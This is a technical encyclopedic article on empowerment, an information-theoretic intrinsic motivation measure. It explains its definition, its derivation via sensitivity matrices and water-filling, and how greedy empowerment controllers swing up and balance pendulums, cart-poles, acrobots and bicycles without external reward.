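# Empowerment maximisation in balancing tasks: pendulums, double pendulums and bicycles without external reward

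## What empowerment is and what the balancing tasks are

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's possible actions could change what it later senses. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot, or a simulated pendulum with a computer program running its motor. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the idea in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They proposed it as a general-purpose drive that would make an animal or a machine prefer some situations to others before anyone had set it a task.

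Researchers have since tried the measure on several simulated machines that control engineers use as test problems, all of which fall over if left alone. A program that only steers towards states of higher empowerment, with no score for being upright, can swing a pendulum up and hold it there, bring a jointed double pendulum upright, and keep a bicycle from tipping.

### Actions, sensors and the channel between them

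An agent acts, the world changes, the agent's sensors register part of the change, and the agent acts again. The introductory survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) models this loop as a chain of random variables for the action, the sensor reading and the state of everything else. Empowerment concerns the part of the loop that leads from an action through the world to a later sensor reading.

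That stretch has the form of a communication channel, which Claude Shannon analysed in 1948 when he founded information theory. On a telegraph line, a sender transmits a symbol and a receiver reads a possibly garbled version of it. Here the agent is both sender and receiver. Its actions are the symbols sent, its later sensor readings are the symbols received, and the physics of the world is the line, which may be noisy.

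Two quantities describe such a channel. Mutual information is how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If H(Y) stands for the uncertainty (entropy) of Y, and H(Y|X) for the uncertainty that remains once X is known, then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The unit is the bit when the logarithm in the entropy has base 2, and the nat when it is the natural logarithm; one bit is about 0.69 nats. If someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two buttons to press, and each button lights its own lamp, the lamps carry one bit of information about which button was pressed. If both buttons light the same lamp, it carries no information about which one was pressed.

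Mutual information depends on how often the sender chooses each input as well as on the wiring. Someone who presses the left button 99 times in 100 sends very little information through a working pair of lamps, because the receiver could have guessed almost every press. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any input distribution can achieve, so it depends on the wiring alone. Klyubin and colleagues noted in 2005 that mutual information is symmetric between its two variables and so doesn't distinguish cause from effect, whereas capacity assumes free control over the input and so measures how much the input can affect the output.

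### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from actions to sensors, computed for a given starting state. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, write it as

C(x) = max over p(a) of I(X′; A | x) = max over p(a) of [ H(X′ | x) − H(X′ | A, x) ].

Here x is the agent's starting state, A is a sequence of n actions (n is called the horizon), p(a) is a probability distribution over all such sequences, and X′ is the state the agent senses after the last action. The first term in the bracket is large when many different outcomes can occur. The second term, which is subtracted, measures the variation in outcomes that the actions do not determine. A leaf in a storm may end up almost anywhere, but the two terms cancel, so it has no empowerment.

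Empowerment, C, is a logarithm, so its exponential is easier to interpret. With C in nats, exp(C) is the effective number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. Salge and colleagues show that in a world with discrete states and no randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states within reach, so exp(C) equals that number. Randomness makes the outcomes overlap, so exp(C) may not be a whole number.

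The action sequences are open-loop, meaning that the calculation fixes all n actions in advance. Balancing requires constant correction, and the controller can still correct its actions because it repeats the calculation at every step.

In continuous systems such as pendulums, positions are real numbers, so in a simulation without noise nearly any two action sequences end at slightly different points. Each end point counts as a separate outcome, and every state therefore has the same empowerment, the logarithm of the number of sequences. Jung and colleagues avoid this by adding a little Gaussian noise to the simulated motion, which can be thought of as the limited precision of a real motor or sensor. Outcomes closer together than the noise then effectively count as one. The noise must be large enough for empowerment to differ between states, but small enough that different actions still have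 distinguishable effects.

The empowerment landscape is the surface of C(x) values over all the states of a system. Numerical algorithms carry out the maximisation for each state.

### A world with three states and a choice among a hundred actions

Jung and colleagues illustrate the definition with a world of three states and two actions. The two actions lead to different states from state 2 and to overlapping sets of states from state 1. State 3 is absorbing, meaning no action gets the agent out of it. The values below are effective numbers of outcomes, exp(C), alongside the results of the same calculation when every action sequence is equally likely instead of optimally weighted.

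| State | 1 step: capacity | 1 step: uniform actions | 2 steps: capacity | 2 steps: uniform actions | 5 steps: capacity | 5 steps: uniform actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.02 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The one-step capacities cover the whole range. State 2 has two actions and two distinct outcomes, so its value is 2. State 3 has one outcome whatever the agent does, so its empowerment is log 1, which is zero. State 1 falls in between, at 1.71.

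The two ways of calculating give different results over a longer horizon. Over five steps there are 32 possible action sequences, and many of those that start in state 2 end in state 3, a dead end. If all 32 are equally likely, these sequences outweigh the rest and the effective number of outcomes drops to 1.14. The capacity stays at 2, because the maximisation gives weight only to sequences with different outcomes. The table also shows that looking further ahead need not raise empowerment, since state 1's empowerment is highest at two steps and declines slightly afterwards.

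Their other example shows more clearly why empowerment uses capacity. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly, the outcome is almost always the first state, and the mutual information is −0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99, or a little over 0.05 nats, which is close to the zero of an agent with no influence. The optimal distribution gives the odd action half the probability and splits the other half among the remaining 99, which raises the mutual information to ln 2, about 0.69 nats. This is the capacity, and it stays the same however many duplicate actions lead to the first state. This matters for balancing because most of the actions available when a pole is nearly upright may well let it fall.

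### Options that the agent need not use

Empowerment measures what an agent could do from a state, regardless of what it will do there. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining the agent's body as an empty shell with its controller removed; empowerment is a property of that shell. Salge and colleagues add that the action distribution that achieves the channel capacity, which is used only to calculate empowerment, differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows.

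Jung and colleagues use the example of a goalkeeper before a penalty kick, who stands in the middle of the goal because he can reach either side from there, although he will dive one way at most. Similarly, an upright pendulum can fall left or right, quickly or slowly, and a controller that favours keeping those options open tends not to use any of them. The balancing results make sense only if having influence is distinguished from using it, because an agent that used its influence to the full would knock the pendulum about.

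### Where the idea came from

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues started from a practical problem with utility functions, the formulas that people who build adaptive systems usually write to score situations. Designers have to write and adjust a new one for each system and task. Living things partly avoid this problem through homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature and blood sugar. The mechanism is general, but evolution had to find the right variables separately for each kind of organism.

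They hypothesised that a local and universal utility function exists. It would be local in that an agent could evaluate it without a long history or knowledge of the whole world, and universal in that it would apply to any species while still reflecting that species' body and niche. They hoped that such a function might help individuals survive and speed up evolution by making the fitness landscape smoother. Natural selection gives an organism very little feedback, and most of it comes too late for that organism to use. A built-in sense of which situations are promising would supply the missing feedback.

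Their examples were the striving for domination among animals, the mating choices that high status gives a chimpanzee, money, and the board game Othello, where having more available moves is usually an advantage. They wrote that seeking more status, power, money and control is a good choice for someone who does not know what to do. They summarised the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They were therefore describing empowerment in terms of power from the start, before later critics did.

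The experiments in that paper did not involve balance. In one, an agent on an infinite grid can reach 61 cells within five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. Adding a box that cannot move lowers empowerment slightly in nearby cells, to 5.86 bits at the lowest, because the box blocks some routes. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment rises near the box, to as much as 7.79 bits. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere again. The formula was the same each time, but changing the dynamics and sensors moved the preferred places from far from the box to close to it. The experiment supports the claim of universality as far as a grid can, and it also shows how much the result depends on the choice of what the agent senses.

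Salge and colleagues, reviewing work up to 2013, distinguish three claims: that organisms behave as if they maximised empowerment, that evolution increases empowerment, and that empowerment is useful in artificial intelligence. They say that none of these yet has conclusive support. The balancing experiments are relevant mainly to the third.

### Greedy empowerment control

A landscape does not move anything by itself. To turn it into behaviour, the experiments use greedy empowerment control: at each step, the agent takes the action whose predicted next state has the highest empowerment. In the version of Jung and colleagues the program

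1. reads the current state of the system,
2. predicts the next state for each action available now,
3. computes the n-step empowerment of each predicted state,
4. carries out the action that leads to the highest value, and starts again.

The third step takes the most computation because, with five actions and a horizon of three steps, it compares 5³ = 125 sequences for every candidate state, and this number grows exponentially with the horizon.

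The method is designed to look only a short way ahead. In the 2008 cart-pole experiment, the controller looks one step ahead to choose an action and ten more to evaluate the result, and Klyubin and colleagues stress that it contains no overall plan to balance anything. In standard optimal control, by contrast, a designer sets a goal, and the algorithm passes information about that goal back through the model until every state has a value that reflects its distance from success. A greedy empowerment controller can only move towards higher empowerment among the states within its short reach. If it swings a pendulum upright, empowerment must already increase in that direction far from the top, and explaining why depends on the physics of pendulums as much as on information theory.

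### The pendulum, the cart-pole, the acrobot and the bicycle

**The pendulum** is a rod fixed at one end to a motor. In the version of Jung and colleagues the rod is 1 metre long and the mass 1 kilogram, and the angle φ, measured from upright, obeys

φ̈ = (1/ml²)(−μφ̇ + mgl sin φ + u),

where u is the motor's torque, m the mass, l the length, g the gravitational acceleration and μ a small friction coefficient of 0.05. Upright is an unstable equilibrium: the rod can rest there, but the gravity term pushes it further out as soon as it leans. Getting there is hard as well, because the motor is weak. Its torque cannot exceed 5 newton-metres, while gravity exerts 9.81 on a horizontal rod. Starting from the hanging position, a steady push can hold the rod at no more than about 31 degrees. The only way up is to swing back and forth and build up energy, which means that at times the motor has to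 drive the rod away from the top in order to reach it later.

**The cart-pole** is a wheeled cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. The hinge has no motor. The controller in the 2008 experiment can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and must balance the pole by moving its base beneath its tip, much as a person balances a broom on a palm. The system is underactuated because one force must control two motions, the cart's travel and the pole's rotation. The task does not include swinging the pole up. If the pole leans too far, no permitted push can stop it from falling.

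**The acrobot** is a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links. The usual comparison is a gymnast on a high bar, who can bend at the hips but cannot twist the bar with the hands. In the simulation of Jung and colleagues both links are 1 metre long and weigh 1 kilogram, and the motor supplies at most 1 newton-metre, against the 4.9 that gravity exerts on a horizontal lower link. The easier of the two standard tasks is to swing the feet above the bar. The harder one is a handstand: the acrobot has to arrive with both links upright and almost no speed, and then stay there. It is underactuated and its motor is weak, so it combines the difficulties of the cart-pole and the pendulum. (Jung and colleagues call the single pendulum underactuated too, on the strength of its weak motor. With one motor for one joint, it is not underactuated in the sense used here.)

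**The bicycle** carries a 60-kilogram rider at a constant 10 kilometres an hour. Its state consists of its lean angle, the handlebar angle, and the rate at which each changes. The rider can shift the common centre of mass sideways by up to 2 centimetres and apply a small torque to the handlebars. The modelled bicycle does not steady itself, so the rider has to keep balancing it, and the handlebars affect the lean only through the turn they produce. The simulation counts the bicycle as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees. It then stays fallen whatever the rider does, so this is an absorbing state with zero empowerment.

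### What "without external reward" means

An external reward is a score or cost that the designer writes to specify the desired behaviour or target state. Jung and colleagues wrote one for the pendulum for comparison. It gives −1 at every step except when the pendulum is very close to upright and at rest, where the penalty shrinks to almost zero. In the empowerment experiments, the designer assigns no such scores, and the program doesn't define upright as a target.

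The program still maximises empowerment, which Jung and colleagues call an intrinsic reward. A reader could reasonably object that this is still a reward, and people did design it. But the objective contains nothing specific to the task. It takes the same form for a bicycle as for a pendulum, and the differences come from each system's transition probabilities.

The experiments also require those probabilities. Without a model of the dynamics, the controller could not predict where each action leads or work out what would be possible from there, so it could not compute empowerment. Either the experimenters supply the equations of motion or the agent learns a model from its own experience.

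Some knowledge of the task also enters less obviously, through the designer's choices. Jung and colleagues say that they informally chose the shortest horizon that achieved the desired effect in each experiment, and that they knew of no way besides trial and error to set the noise, horizon and time-step length together. The people choosing the settings therefore knew what success looked like. The designer also picks the list of actions, which for the acrobot included a ready-made balancing controller that works close to the handstand. For the bicycle, making every state beyond the 12-degree limit absorbing has much the same effect as a penalty for falling, although a bicycle on its side really has stopped responding to its rider. The single pendulum has no absorbing state, and the motor can still move it when it hangs straight down, so the preference for upright must come from something other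 than avoiding a dead end.

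## Theory: why the upright position has high empowerment

Gravity amplifies a small push on an upright pendulum into a fall, to the left or right depending on the direction of the push. The same push on a hanging pendulum produces only a small swing, because gravity pulls it back. According to *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017), a weak motor can steer a pendulum to more states from the top than from the bottom. Since empowerment is the logarithm of the effective number of such states, it should be higher at the top.

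This intuition doesn't explain how much higher empowerment is in the upright position, or how a controller with a short horizon finds its way up from the bottom. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) answer much of this with a derivation in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. They note that most earlier work relied on simulated cases and ad hoc approximations. Their result relates empowerment to how sensitive later states are to earlier actions, which control theory and the study of chaos already had tools to analyse.

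### The sensitivity matrix

The derivation starts from a general equation of motion,

dx = f(x) dt + b(x) da + dη.

Here x is the state, a is the action, η is a random disturbance, and f(x) is the rate at which the state changes without any action or disturbance. The control gain b(x) determines how strongly an action changes each state variable. For a pendulum, x is the angle φ (measured from upright) and the angular velocity φ̇, and the motor's torque directly changes only the velocity.

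Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the actions and the disturbances are small. They first compute the path that the system would follow without either, and then treat each action as the cause of a small deviation from that path. With time cut into short steps, an action at step r changes the state at step r + 1 by an amount b. Every later step multiplies the deviation by the Jacobian J of the motion, a table of how much each state variable after the step depends on each variable before it. The effect of the action on the state at a later step s is therefore a product:

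∂x_s/∂a_r = J_(s−1) · J_(s−2) · … · J_(r+1) · b(x_r).

The sensitivity matrix F collects these numbers for every action in the sequence and every later state variable of interest. It turns a list of small actions δa into a list of deviations δx:

δx = F δa + noise.

The relation is linear in the deviations, but F depends on the path, which differs for each starting state. Empowerment can therefore still vary nonlinearly with the starting state.

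For the pendulum, all of this fits into one line. If φ(t) is the path without pushes and δφ a small deviation from it, then

δφ̈ = ω² cos φ(t) · δφ + (push), with ω² = g/l.

The factor cos φ(t) is positive while the rod is above the horizontal, so gravity pushes the deviation away from zero. Below the horizontal, the factor is negative and gravity pulls the deviation back toward zero.

### Noise, capacity and water-filling

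The matrix equation includes process noise, which disturbs the motion as gusts of wind would, and observation noise, which blurs the reading of the final state. In the preprint of their paper, Tiomkin and colleagues point out that a pendulum's dynamics amplify process noise in the same way as the torque. With process noise alone, the upright state would lose much of its advantage, because gravity would magnify the disturbance along with the torque's effect. Observation noise sets a fixed resolution for the final reading, so empowerment values at different states can be compared.

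The capacity is easiest to see with one action and one reading, y = s·a + n. The gain s is the amount by which the reading changes per unit of action. The action a has variance P, which the literature calls its power, and the Gaussian noise n has variance N. The reading then has variance s²P + N, of which N is noise. The entropy of a Gaussian variable increases with half the logarithm of its variance, so subtracting the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the reading gives

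C = ½ ln(1 + s²P/N).

A Gaussian distribution of actions maximises the mutual information between actions and outcomes for a given power P, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. Without a limit on P, the capacity would be infinite, since large enough actions would make every outcome distinguishable. P limits the actions considered in the calculation, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012) warn in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* against interpreting it as physical power.

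With many actions and several state variables, a standard matrix operation called singular value decomposition splits the problem into separate channels. It finds patterns of action that each produce their own pattern of change in the final state, without interfering with one another. The gain of each pattern is a singular value s_i of the matrix F, and the capacities add up:

C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + s_i² P_i/N), where the P_i are not negative and sum to P.

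P_i is the share of the power that goes into channel i. A pendulum has two state variables, so it has at most two channels however long the action sequence is. If the sensors have different noise levels, Salge and colleagues first divide each reading by the standard deviation of its noise, which leaves the mutual information unchanged.

Water-filling sets each share to P_i = μ − N/s_i² where that is positive and to zero elsewhere, with the level μ chosen so that the shares sum to P. The strongest channel receives power first, as water fills the deepest part of a vessel first, and a weaker channel receives power only once μ exceeds its N/s_i². An agent's empowerment therefore depends only on its strongest channel when P is small, and weaker channels contribute as P grows.

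Both papers print this formula with s_i where s_i² belongs, and describe s_i as a singular value. The square is needed because, as in the one-channel case above, doubling the gain doubles the signal's amplitude and so quadruples its variance. The equation that Salge and colleagues give just before their formula also implies the square. The printed version would be correct if s_i stood for the eigenvalues of F multiplied by its own transpose, which are the squares of the singular values. Omitting the square changes the empowerment values, but for a single channel it cannot change which of two states has the higher empowerment.

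### A worked comparison of four states

The following numbers illustrate the formula, with squared gains, in a simple case and do not appear in any of the cited papers. The pendulum has no friction and m = l = 1, so ω² = 9.81 and ω is about 3.13 per second. A single impulse at the start changes the velocity slightly, and after T = 0.5 seconds the sensors read the angle and the velocity with independent noise of the same numerical size. The power-to-noise ratio P/N is 100. A typical impulse of 0.1 radians per second and sensor noise of 0.01 would give that ratio and keep the deviations small.

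At upright the factor cos φ is 1. The deviation equation becomes δφ̈ = ω²δφ, and its response to an impulse of size 1 is sinh(ωT)/ω in angle and cosh(ωT) in velocity. These are about 0.73 and 2.50. At the hanging position cos φ is −1, and the responses are sin(ωT)/ω and cos(ωT), about 0.32 and 0.005. With one impulse there is one channel, and its squared gain is the sum of the squared responses:

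- Upright: 0.731² + 2.498² ≈ 6.776, so C = ½ ln(1 + 677.6) ≈ 3.26 nats.
- Hanging: 0.319² + 0.005² ≈ 0.102, so C = ½ ln(1 + 10.2) ≈ 1.21 nats.

For states away from the two equilibria the factor cos φ(t) changes along the path, and the responses come from integrating the equation numerically.

| Starting state | Angle response | Velocity response | Capacity (nats) | Effective outcomes, exp(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
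| Upright, at rest | 0.73 | 2.50 | 3.26 | 26 |
| Leaning 30° from upright, at rest | 0.67 | 1.89 | 3.00 | 20 |
| At the bottom, moving at 5 rad/s | 0.42 | 0.77 | 2.17 | 8.8 |
| At the bottom, at rest | 0.32 | 0.005 | 1.21 | 3.3 |

The hanging pendulum's velocity response is close to zero because half a second is almost exactly a quarter of its two-second period. By then the rod has lost the velocity it gained from the impulse as it climbed. With the unsquared formula, the values would be 2.78 nats for upright and 1.75 for hanging, so upright would still be higher, but by about half as much.

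The result does not depend on giving angle noise and velocity noise the same size, which is an arbitrary choice because the two have different units. For every positive ωT, sinh(ωT) is larger than |sin(ωT)|, and cosh(ωT) is larger than |cos(ωT)|. Both the angle and the velocity therefore respond more in the upright position than in the hanging position, so upright has higher empowerment under any relative weighting of the two noises. If the sensor reads only the angle, for example, the capacities are 2.00 nats upright and 1.21 nats hanging.

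The size of the gap depends on the horizon. After 0.1 seconds gravity has had little time to act, and the same calculation gives 2.36 nats for upright and 2.26 for hanging. In Salge and colleagues' step-by-step model, action sequences shorter than three steps produced an essentially flat landscape, because gravity's effect on the first action had not yet reached the final state.

A motor can push throughout the half second, which brings in the second channel. Suppose the expected square of the torque, integrated over the half second, is 100 times the noise variance. (This budget has different units from the earlier one, so these capacities can be compared with each other but not with those in the table.) The squared gains at upright are about 1.22 and 0.006, so water-filling puts all the power into the stronger channel, for a capacity of 2.41 nats. The hanging pendulum has squared gains of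 0.26 and 0.014. Its channels are less unequal, so water-filling puts about 83 per cent of the power into the stronger channel and the rest into the weaker, for a capacity of 1.67 nats. As the power increases further, the second channel helps the hanging state more than the upright one, and the upright position's lead shrinks towards 0.33 nats.

In this example the order never reverses, but Salge and colleagues found landscapes in which it does for some pairs of states. With time steps of 0.7 seconds and high power, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed there. They explain this by water-filling: a state with one very strong channel has the highest empowerment at low power, but a state with two good channels can exceed it at high power. They also noticed that the change roughly coincided with the motor becoming strong enough to move the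 pendulum to any state without swinging it back and forth first, so the preference for the upright position may be limited to agents with weak motors.

Comparing a few states does not prove that upright has the highest empowerment of any state. For a single impulse on a frictionless pendulum, however, no starting angle or speed can produce larger responses than starting upright and at rest, which gives sinh(ωT)/ω and cosh(ωT). This is because the magnitude of ω² cos φ(t) never exceeds ω², whatever the path. The bound does not apply to sequences of actions, in which the weaker channel also counts, or to other machines. For those, the evidence that upright is the maximum comes from computed landscapes.

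### Why the controller holds the pendulum still

Empowerment depends on the pushes that the controller could make, whether or not it makes them, so a controller that maximises empowerment can keep the pendulum motionless in its most sensitive state. Any push large enough to matter would move the rod to a state with less empowerment (3.00 nats at a lean of 30 degrees, compared with 3.26 at upright), so the best choice is to stay upright.

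The controller must also be able to keep the rod upright. An upright rod at rest is in equilibrium, so it needs no torque to stay there. Once it leans by an angle φ, the torque needed to stop it from falling is mgl sin φ, which is about 0.1 newton-metres at 0.01 radians. A motor limited to 1 newton-metre, as in the simulations of Tiomkin and colleagues, could hold a resting rod at a lean of up to about 6 degrees. The controller corrects the lean long before that, and in those simulations the torque dropped to very small values at the top. Instability helps the controller, because gravity amplifies a well-timed correction just as it amplifies a disturbance.

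High empowerment alone does not guarantee that a system will stay in a state. If the system cannot rest there, it will pass through. And in a machine with fewer motors than joints, the available torque may not act in the direction needed for a correction. Tiomkin and colleagues raise this worry about the double pendulum, whose motor sits between the two links, and call it surprising that their algorithm balances it anyway. They also ask whether steering towards sensitive states could destabilise a system. They do not expect runaway behaviour when power is limited, but leave the formal analysis to later work.

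### How a short-sighted controller pumps energy into the swing

The controller builds up energy over several swings without being instructed to. This happens because empowerment depends on the pendulum's path over the horizon, φ(t) in the deviation equation, and therefore on its speed as well as its current angle. In the three-step matrix of Salge and colleagues, only one entry varies from state to state. It contains the cosine of the angle the rod will reach two steps later if the motor applies no torque.

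A pendulum that passes the bottom at 5 radians per second will be about 101 degrees from the bottom half a second later, just above the horizontal. For most of that time, gravity counteracts deviations in the rod's motion less strongly than it does at the bottom, and by the end it has begun to amplify them. This is why the capacity in the table is 2.17 nats for the moving pendulum and 1.21 for the resting one, although both start at the same angle.

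The greedy controller compares the empowerment of the states that its next push could lead to. At the bottom of a swing, faster states have higher empowerment, so the controller pushes in the direction of motion. Mechanical power is torque times angular velocity, so each such push adds energy and the next swing goes higher. From rest, a push in either direction is equally good.

Raising the rod from hanging to upright takes 2mgl, or 19.6 joules. A motor with a torque of 1 newton-metre does 1 joule of work per radian, so even if it always pushes in the direction of motion, the rod has to swing through a total of almost 20 radians, equivalent to about three full turns, to reach the top. This is consistent with a controller that gets there through many small gains in energy, none of which requires a plan for the whole manoeuvre.

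Near the top, the controller starts to favour low speed over high speed, so it brakes. A fast rod would swing past upright and spend the rest of the horizon at angles where cos φ is smaller, so its responses would be smaller than those of a rod at rest.

This account explains the direction of the pushes at the bottom and the braking at the top, but it doesn't prove that the pendulum can get from one to the other without getting stuck. Salge and colleagues stress that greedy empowerment control is not the same as following the empowerment gradient, because a moving pendulum will change its angle whatever the motor does, and this can carry it away from a region of high empowerment. The horizon also has to be long enough. As the time steps in their model become very short, empowerment approaches a function of the angle alone, so speed no longer affects it. In the worst case, the motor then pushes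 steadily towards the top until gravity balances the torque, and the pendulum stays there.

### Lyapunov exponents in the directions an agent can control

Chaos theory measures sensitivity with the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart over a long time. A positive exponent means that small differences grow, as they do in the weather.

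Tiomkin and colleagues show that a relative of empowerment reduces to a restricted form of this measure. They define a generalised empowerment with separate settings for when the agent acts and when it observes the result. If the agent acts once and observes the outcome after a very long time, the relevant part of the sensitivity matrix yields what they call control Lyapunov exponents:

Λ = lim (M Mᵀ)^(1/s) as s → ∞, with M = ∂x_s/∂a_r.

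M is the effect of one action on the state s steps later, Mᵀ is its transpose, and the exponents are the logarithms of the eigenvalues of Λ. If the agent can push the state in every direction, these are the usual Lyapunov exponents, up to a constant factor that depends on convention. Otherwise, only the directions its actions can disturb contribute.

With that restriction, empowerment does not favour a state merely because it is chaotic. Other settings of the same formula give ordinary empowerment and a variant of causal entropic forcing, a related principle that favours states with many possible future paths.

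For the upright pendulum, the responses sinh(ωT)/ω and cosh(ωT) both approach a multiple of exp(ωT), so the growth rate is ω, about 3.13 per second. In the linear calculation, each additional second of horizon therefore adds about 3.13 nats of capacity. For the hanging pendulum, the responses only oscillate, so the growth rate is zero, and with the same power-to-noise ratio of 100 the capacity never exceeds 2.31 nats. At long horizons, the difference in empowerment between the two positions comes mostly from their different Lyapunov exponents.

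The connection also suggests that in other machines, states from which deviations grow quickly in directions the motors can influence will tend to have high empowerment. Unstable equilibria are natural examples. Tiomkin and colleagues treat this as a limitation as well as an explanation, because the method leads an agent only to very specific points of the state space. A task that requires the agent to be elsewhere needs a goal from another source.

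### Where the derivation stops

The mathematics holds only for small actions, but the behaviour of interest includes large ones. Tiomkin and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that a strong motor could force any outcome, making the problem trivial. The linear calculation still goes wrong at long horizons, because it lets the capacity of an upright pendulum increase forever, whereas a real rod can be at most half a turn from the top. It also requires Gaussian noise and smooth motion. Salge and colleagues call collisions the most critical problem for the approach, because a sudden impact can make the linear approximation arbitrarily bad.

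Within these limits, the approximation is fast. Salge and colleagues report that it computes a pendulum's empowerment landscape for more than two steps ahead in less than one second, while older methods took days. Tiomkin and colleagues repeatedly shortened the time step at three states of the pendulum, and the computed empowerment converged at each one. The shape of the landscape is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of discretising time.

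The derivation explains why the empowerment peak at upright is high, but not how far from upright the slopes leading to it begin. A peak's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a controller ends up at that peak. Jung and colleagues described empowerment as creating such basins around salient states. They argued that it provides a natural utility function for some control problems, typically those in which the aim is to keep a system "alive" and wrong actions lead to its "death", or zero empowerment. They left open which systems have basins wide enough for greedy control to work.

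Salge and colleagues compared four ways of approximating a weak pendulum's empowerment landscape. All four gave low empowerment at the bottom and high empowerment at the top and along a path between them. They considered the path particularly important because a greedy controller would have nothing to follow without it. It is harder to explain why a pendulum's dynamics should produce such a path, or to predict whether another machine's will. Tiomkin and colleagues observe that their landscape and trajectories for the pendulum look much like those that optimal control produces with a reward for being upright. They say the connection between the two methods needs further investigation.

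Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, identified one reason why a basin can be too small. Ordinary empowerment is calculated from action sequences fixed in advance, so it ignores the agent's ability to correct for disturbances on the way. Their test world is a grid in which a three-step bridge, with deadly water on both sides, leads from a narrow corridor to a large open area. At each step, wind may move the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Most fixed sequences that begin on the bridge risk ending in the water, so empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge before it rises again. A greedy agent therefore stays in the corridor, although it would have far more options on the other side.

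Their alternative, process empowerment, replaces the fixed sequences with feedback policies, which choose each action based on what has happened so far. It is the largest mutual information between the final state and the whole record of actions and observations leading to it. On the windy bridge, process empowerment rises steadily from the corridor to the open area, and the trap disappears. In a world without randomness, the two measures are equal. However, process empowerment also credits the agent with some information that comes from observed disturbances rather than from its own actions. They chose this partly because it lets them compute the value with an extension of a standard algorithm.

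The windy bridge shows that the width of a basin depends on how one calculates empowerment as well as on the physics. Balancing tasks resemble it in one respect, since feedback may easily correct a disturbance that would ruin a fixed sequence of pushes. But Tiomkin, Salge and Polani studied only discrete worlds and left continuous ones, such as pendulums, to future work. They give no way to tell from a machine's equations of motion whether its basin is wide, and researchers have had to find out by simulating balancing machines one at a time.

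## Simulations with known equations: the single pendulum and the cart-pole

The earliest balancing simulations used the cart-pole and the single pendulum. The experimenters gave the controller the equations of motion, so it did not have to learn what its actions would do. The pole starts above the cart in a balancing task and hanging down in a swing-up task.

| Experiment | Task | Actions | Horizon | Noise or resolution | Reported result |
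|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues, cart-pole | Balance | Push of 10 N, left or right | 10 actions, 0.6 s | Angle in 101 bins, 625 nearby starting states | Balances |
| Jung and colleagues, pendulum | Swing up and balance | Five torques up to 5 N·m | 3 actions, 0.6 s | Gaussian, variance 0.01 | Upright and balanced in a 20 s run |
| Salge and colleagues, pendulum | Swing up and balance | Evenly spaced pushes up to a limit | 4 actions of 0.1 to 1.5 s | Gaussian, variance 1 | Depends on the settings |
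| Tiomkin and colleagues, pendulum | Swing up and balance | Any torque up to 1 N·m | 0.5 s | Gaussian noise on the final reading | Upright after about 13 s |
| Tiomkin and colleagues, cart-pole | Swing up and balance | Any force up to 1 unit | Not given | Not given | Upright by the end of a 20 s run |

### Balancing a pole on a cart

The cart-pole of Klyubin and colleagues has four state variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle from upright and angular speed. The cart weighs 1 kilogram. The pole is 1 metre long and weighs 0.1 kilograms. The controller must always push either left or right, so it has to balance the pole by alternating pushes.

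To compute the empowerment of a state, the program simulates all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, each push lasting 0.06 seconds. The only sensor reading is the pole's angle at the end, which the program sorts into one of 101 equal bins about 1.8 degrees wide. It repeats the simulation from 625 starting states that differ from the original by at most 0.002 in each variable. This spread acts as noise, because the pole can then end in more than one bin after the same sequence.

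Bins can create differences in empowerment that are not in the physics. In their survey, Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with a sensor that rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can reach two different readings, but from 1.0 only one, even though the line is the same everywhere. The empowerment curve for the cart-pole has small irregularities, which Klyubin and colleagues attribute partly to sampling error and probably also to branching points in the dynamics.

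For a pole that starts at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is upright and drops abruptly to zero beyond a critical angle of lean, where the pole lands on the cart however the cart is pushed. A fallen pole stays down because, in the model's equations, pushing the cart does not turn a horizontal pole.

In this experiment, empowerment is zero once the pole has fallen because the agent senses only the pole's angle. Ten pushes in the same direction still move the cart by about 1.6 metres when the pole is flat, so an agent that also sensed the cart's position would keep a good deal of empowerment after a fall.

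When Klyubin and colleagues also varied the pole's initial angular speed, they found that some states in which the pole leans to one side while swinging back towards upright have higher empowerment than the upright pole at rest. The difference is up to 0.07 bits, or about 5 per cent more effective outcomes. These peaks persisted when they changed the parameters of the cart-pole, but disappeared for a pole with a motor at its base and no cart. An experimenter can start the simulation in one of these states, but the controller cannot reach one and stay there by its own pushes.

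The controller is therefore limited to states it can sustain. Klyubin and colleagues report that greedy empowerment control balances the pole. The controller chooses each push using only the pole's angle and angular speed, and ignores the cart's position and speed. This works because the physics is the same on a cart moving at constant speed, but it means nothing keeps the cart near its starting point.

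They do not give the number of runs, their length or the starting angles. Their equations imply that a full push can rescue a resting pole that leans by up to about 43 degrees, so the controller had considerable room for error. Empowerment is also zero once a fall is unavoidable, so the landscape sharply separates success from failure. A swing-up is a harder test because the controller starts far from the peak and has to reach it.

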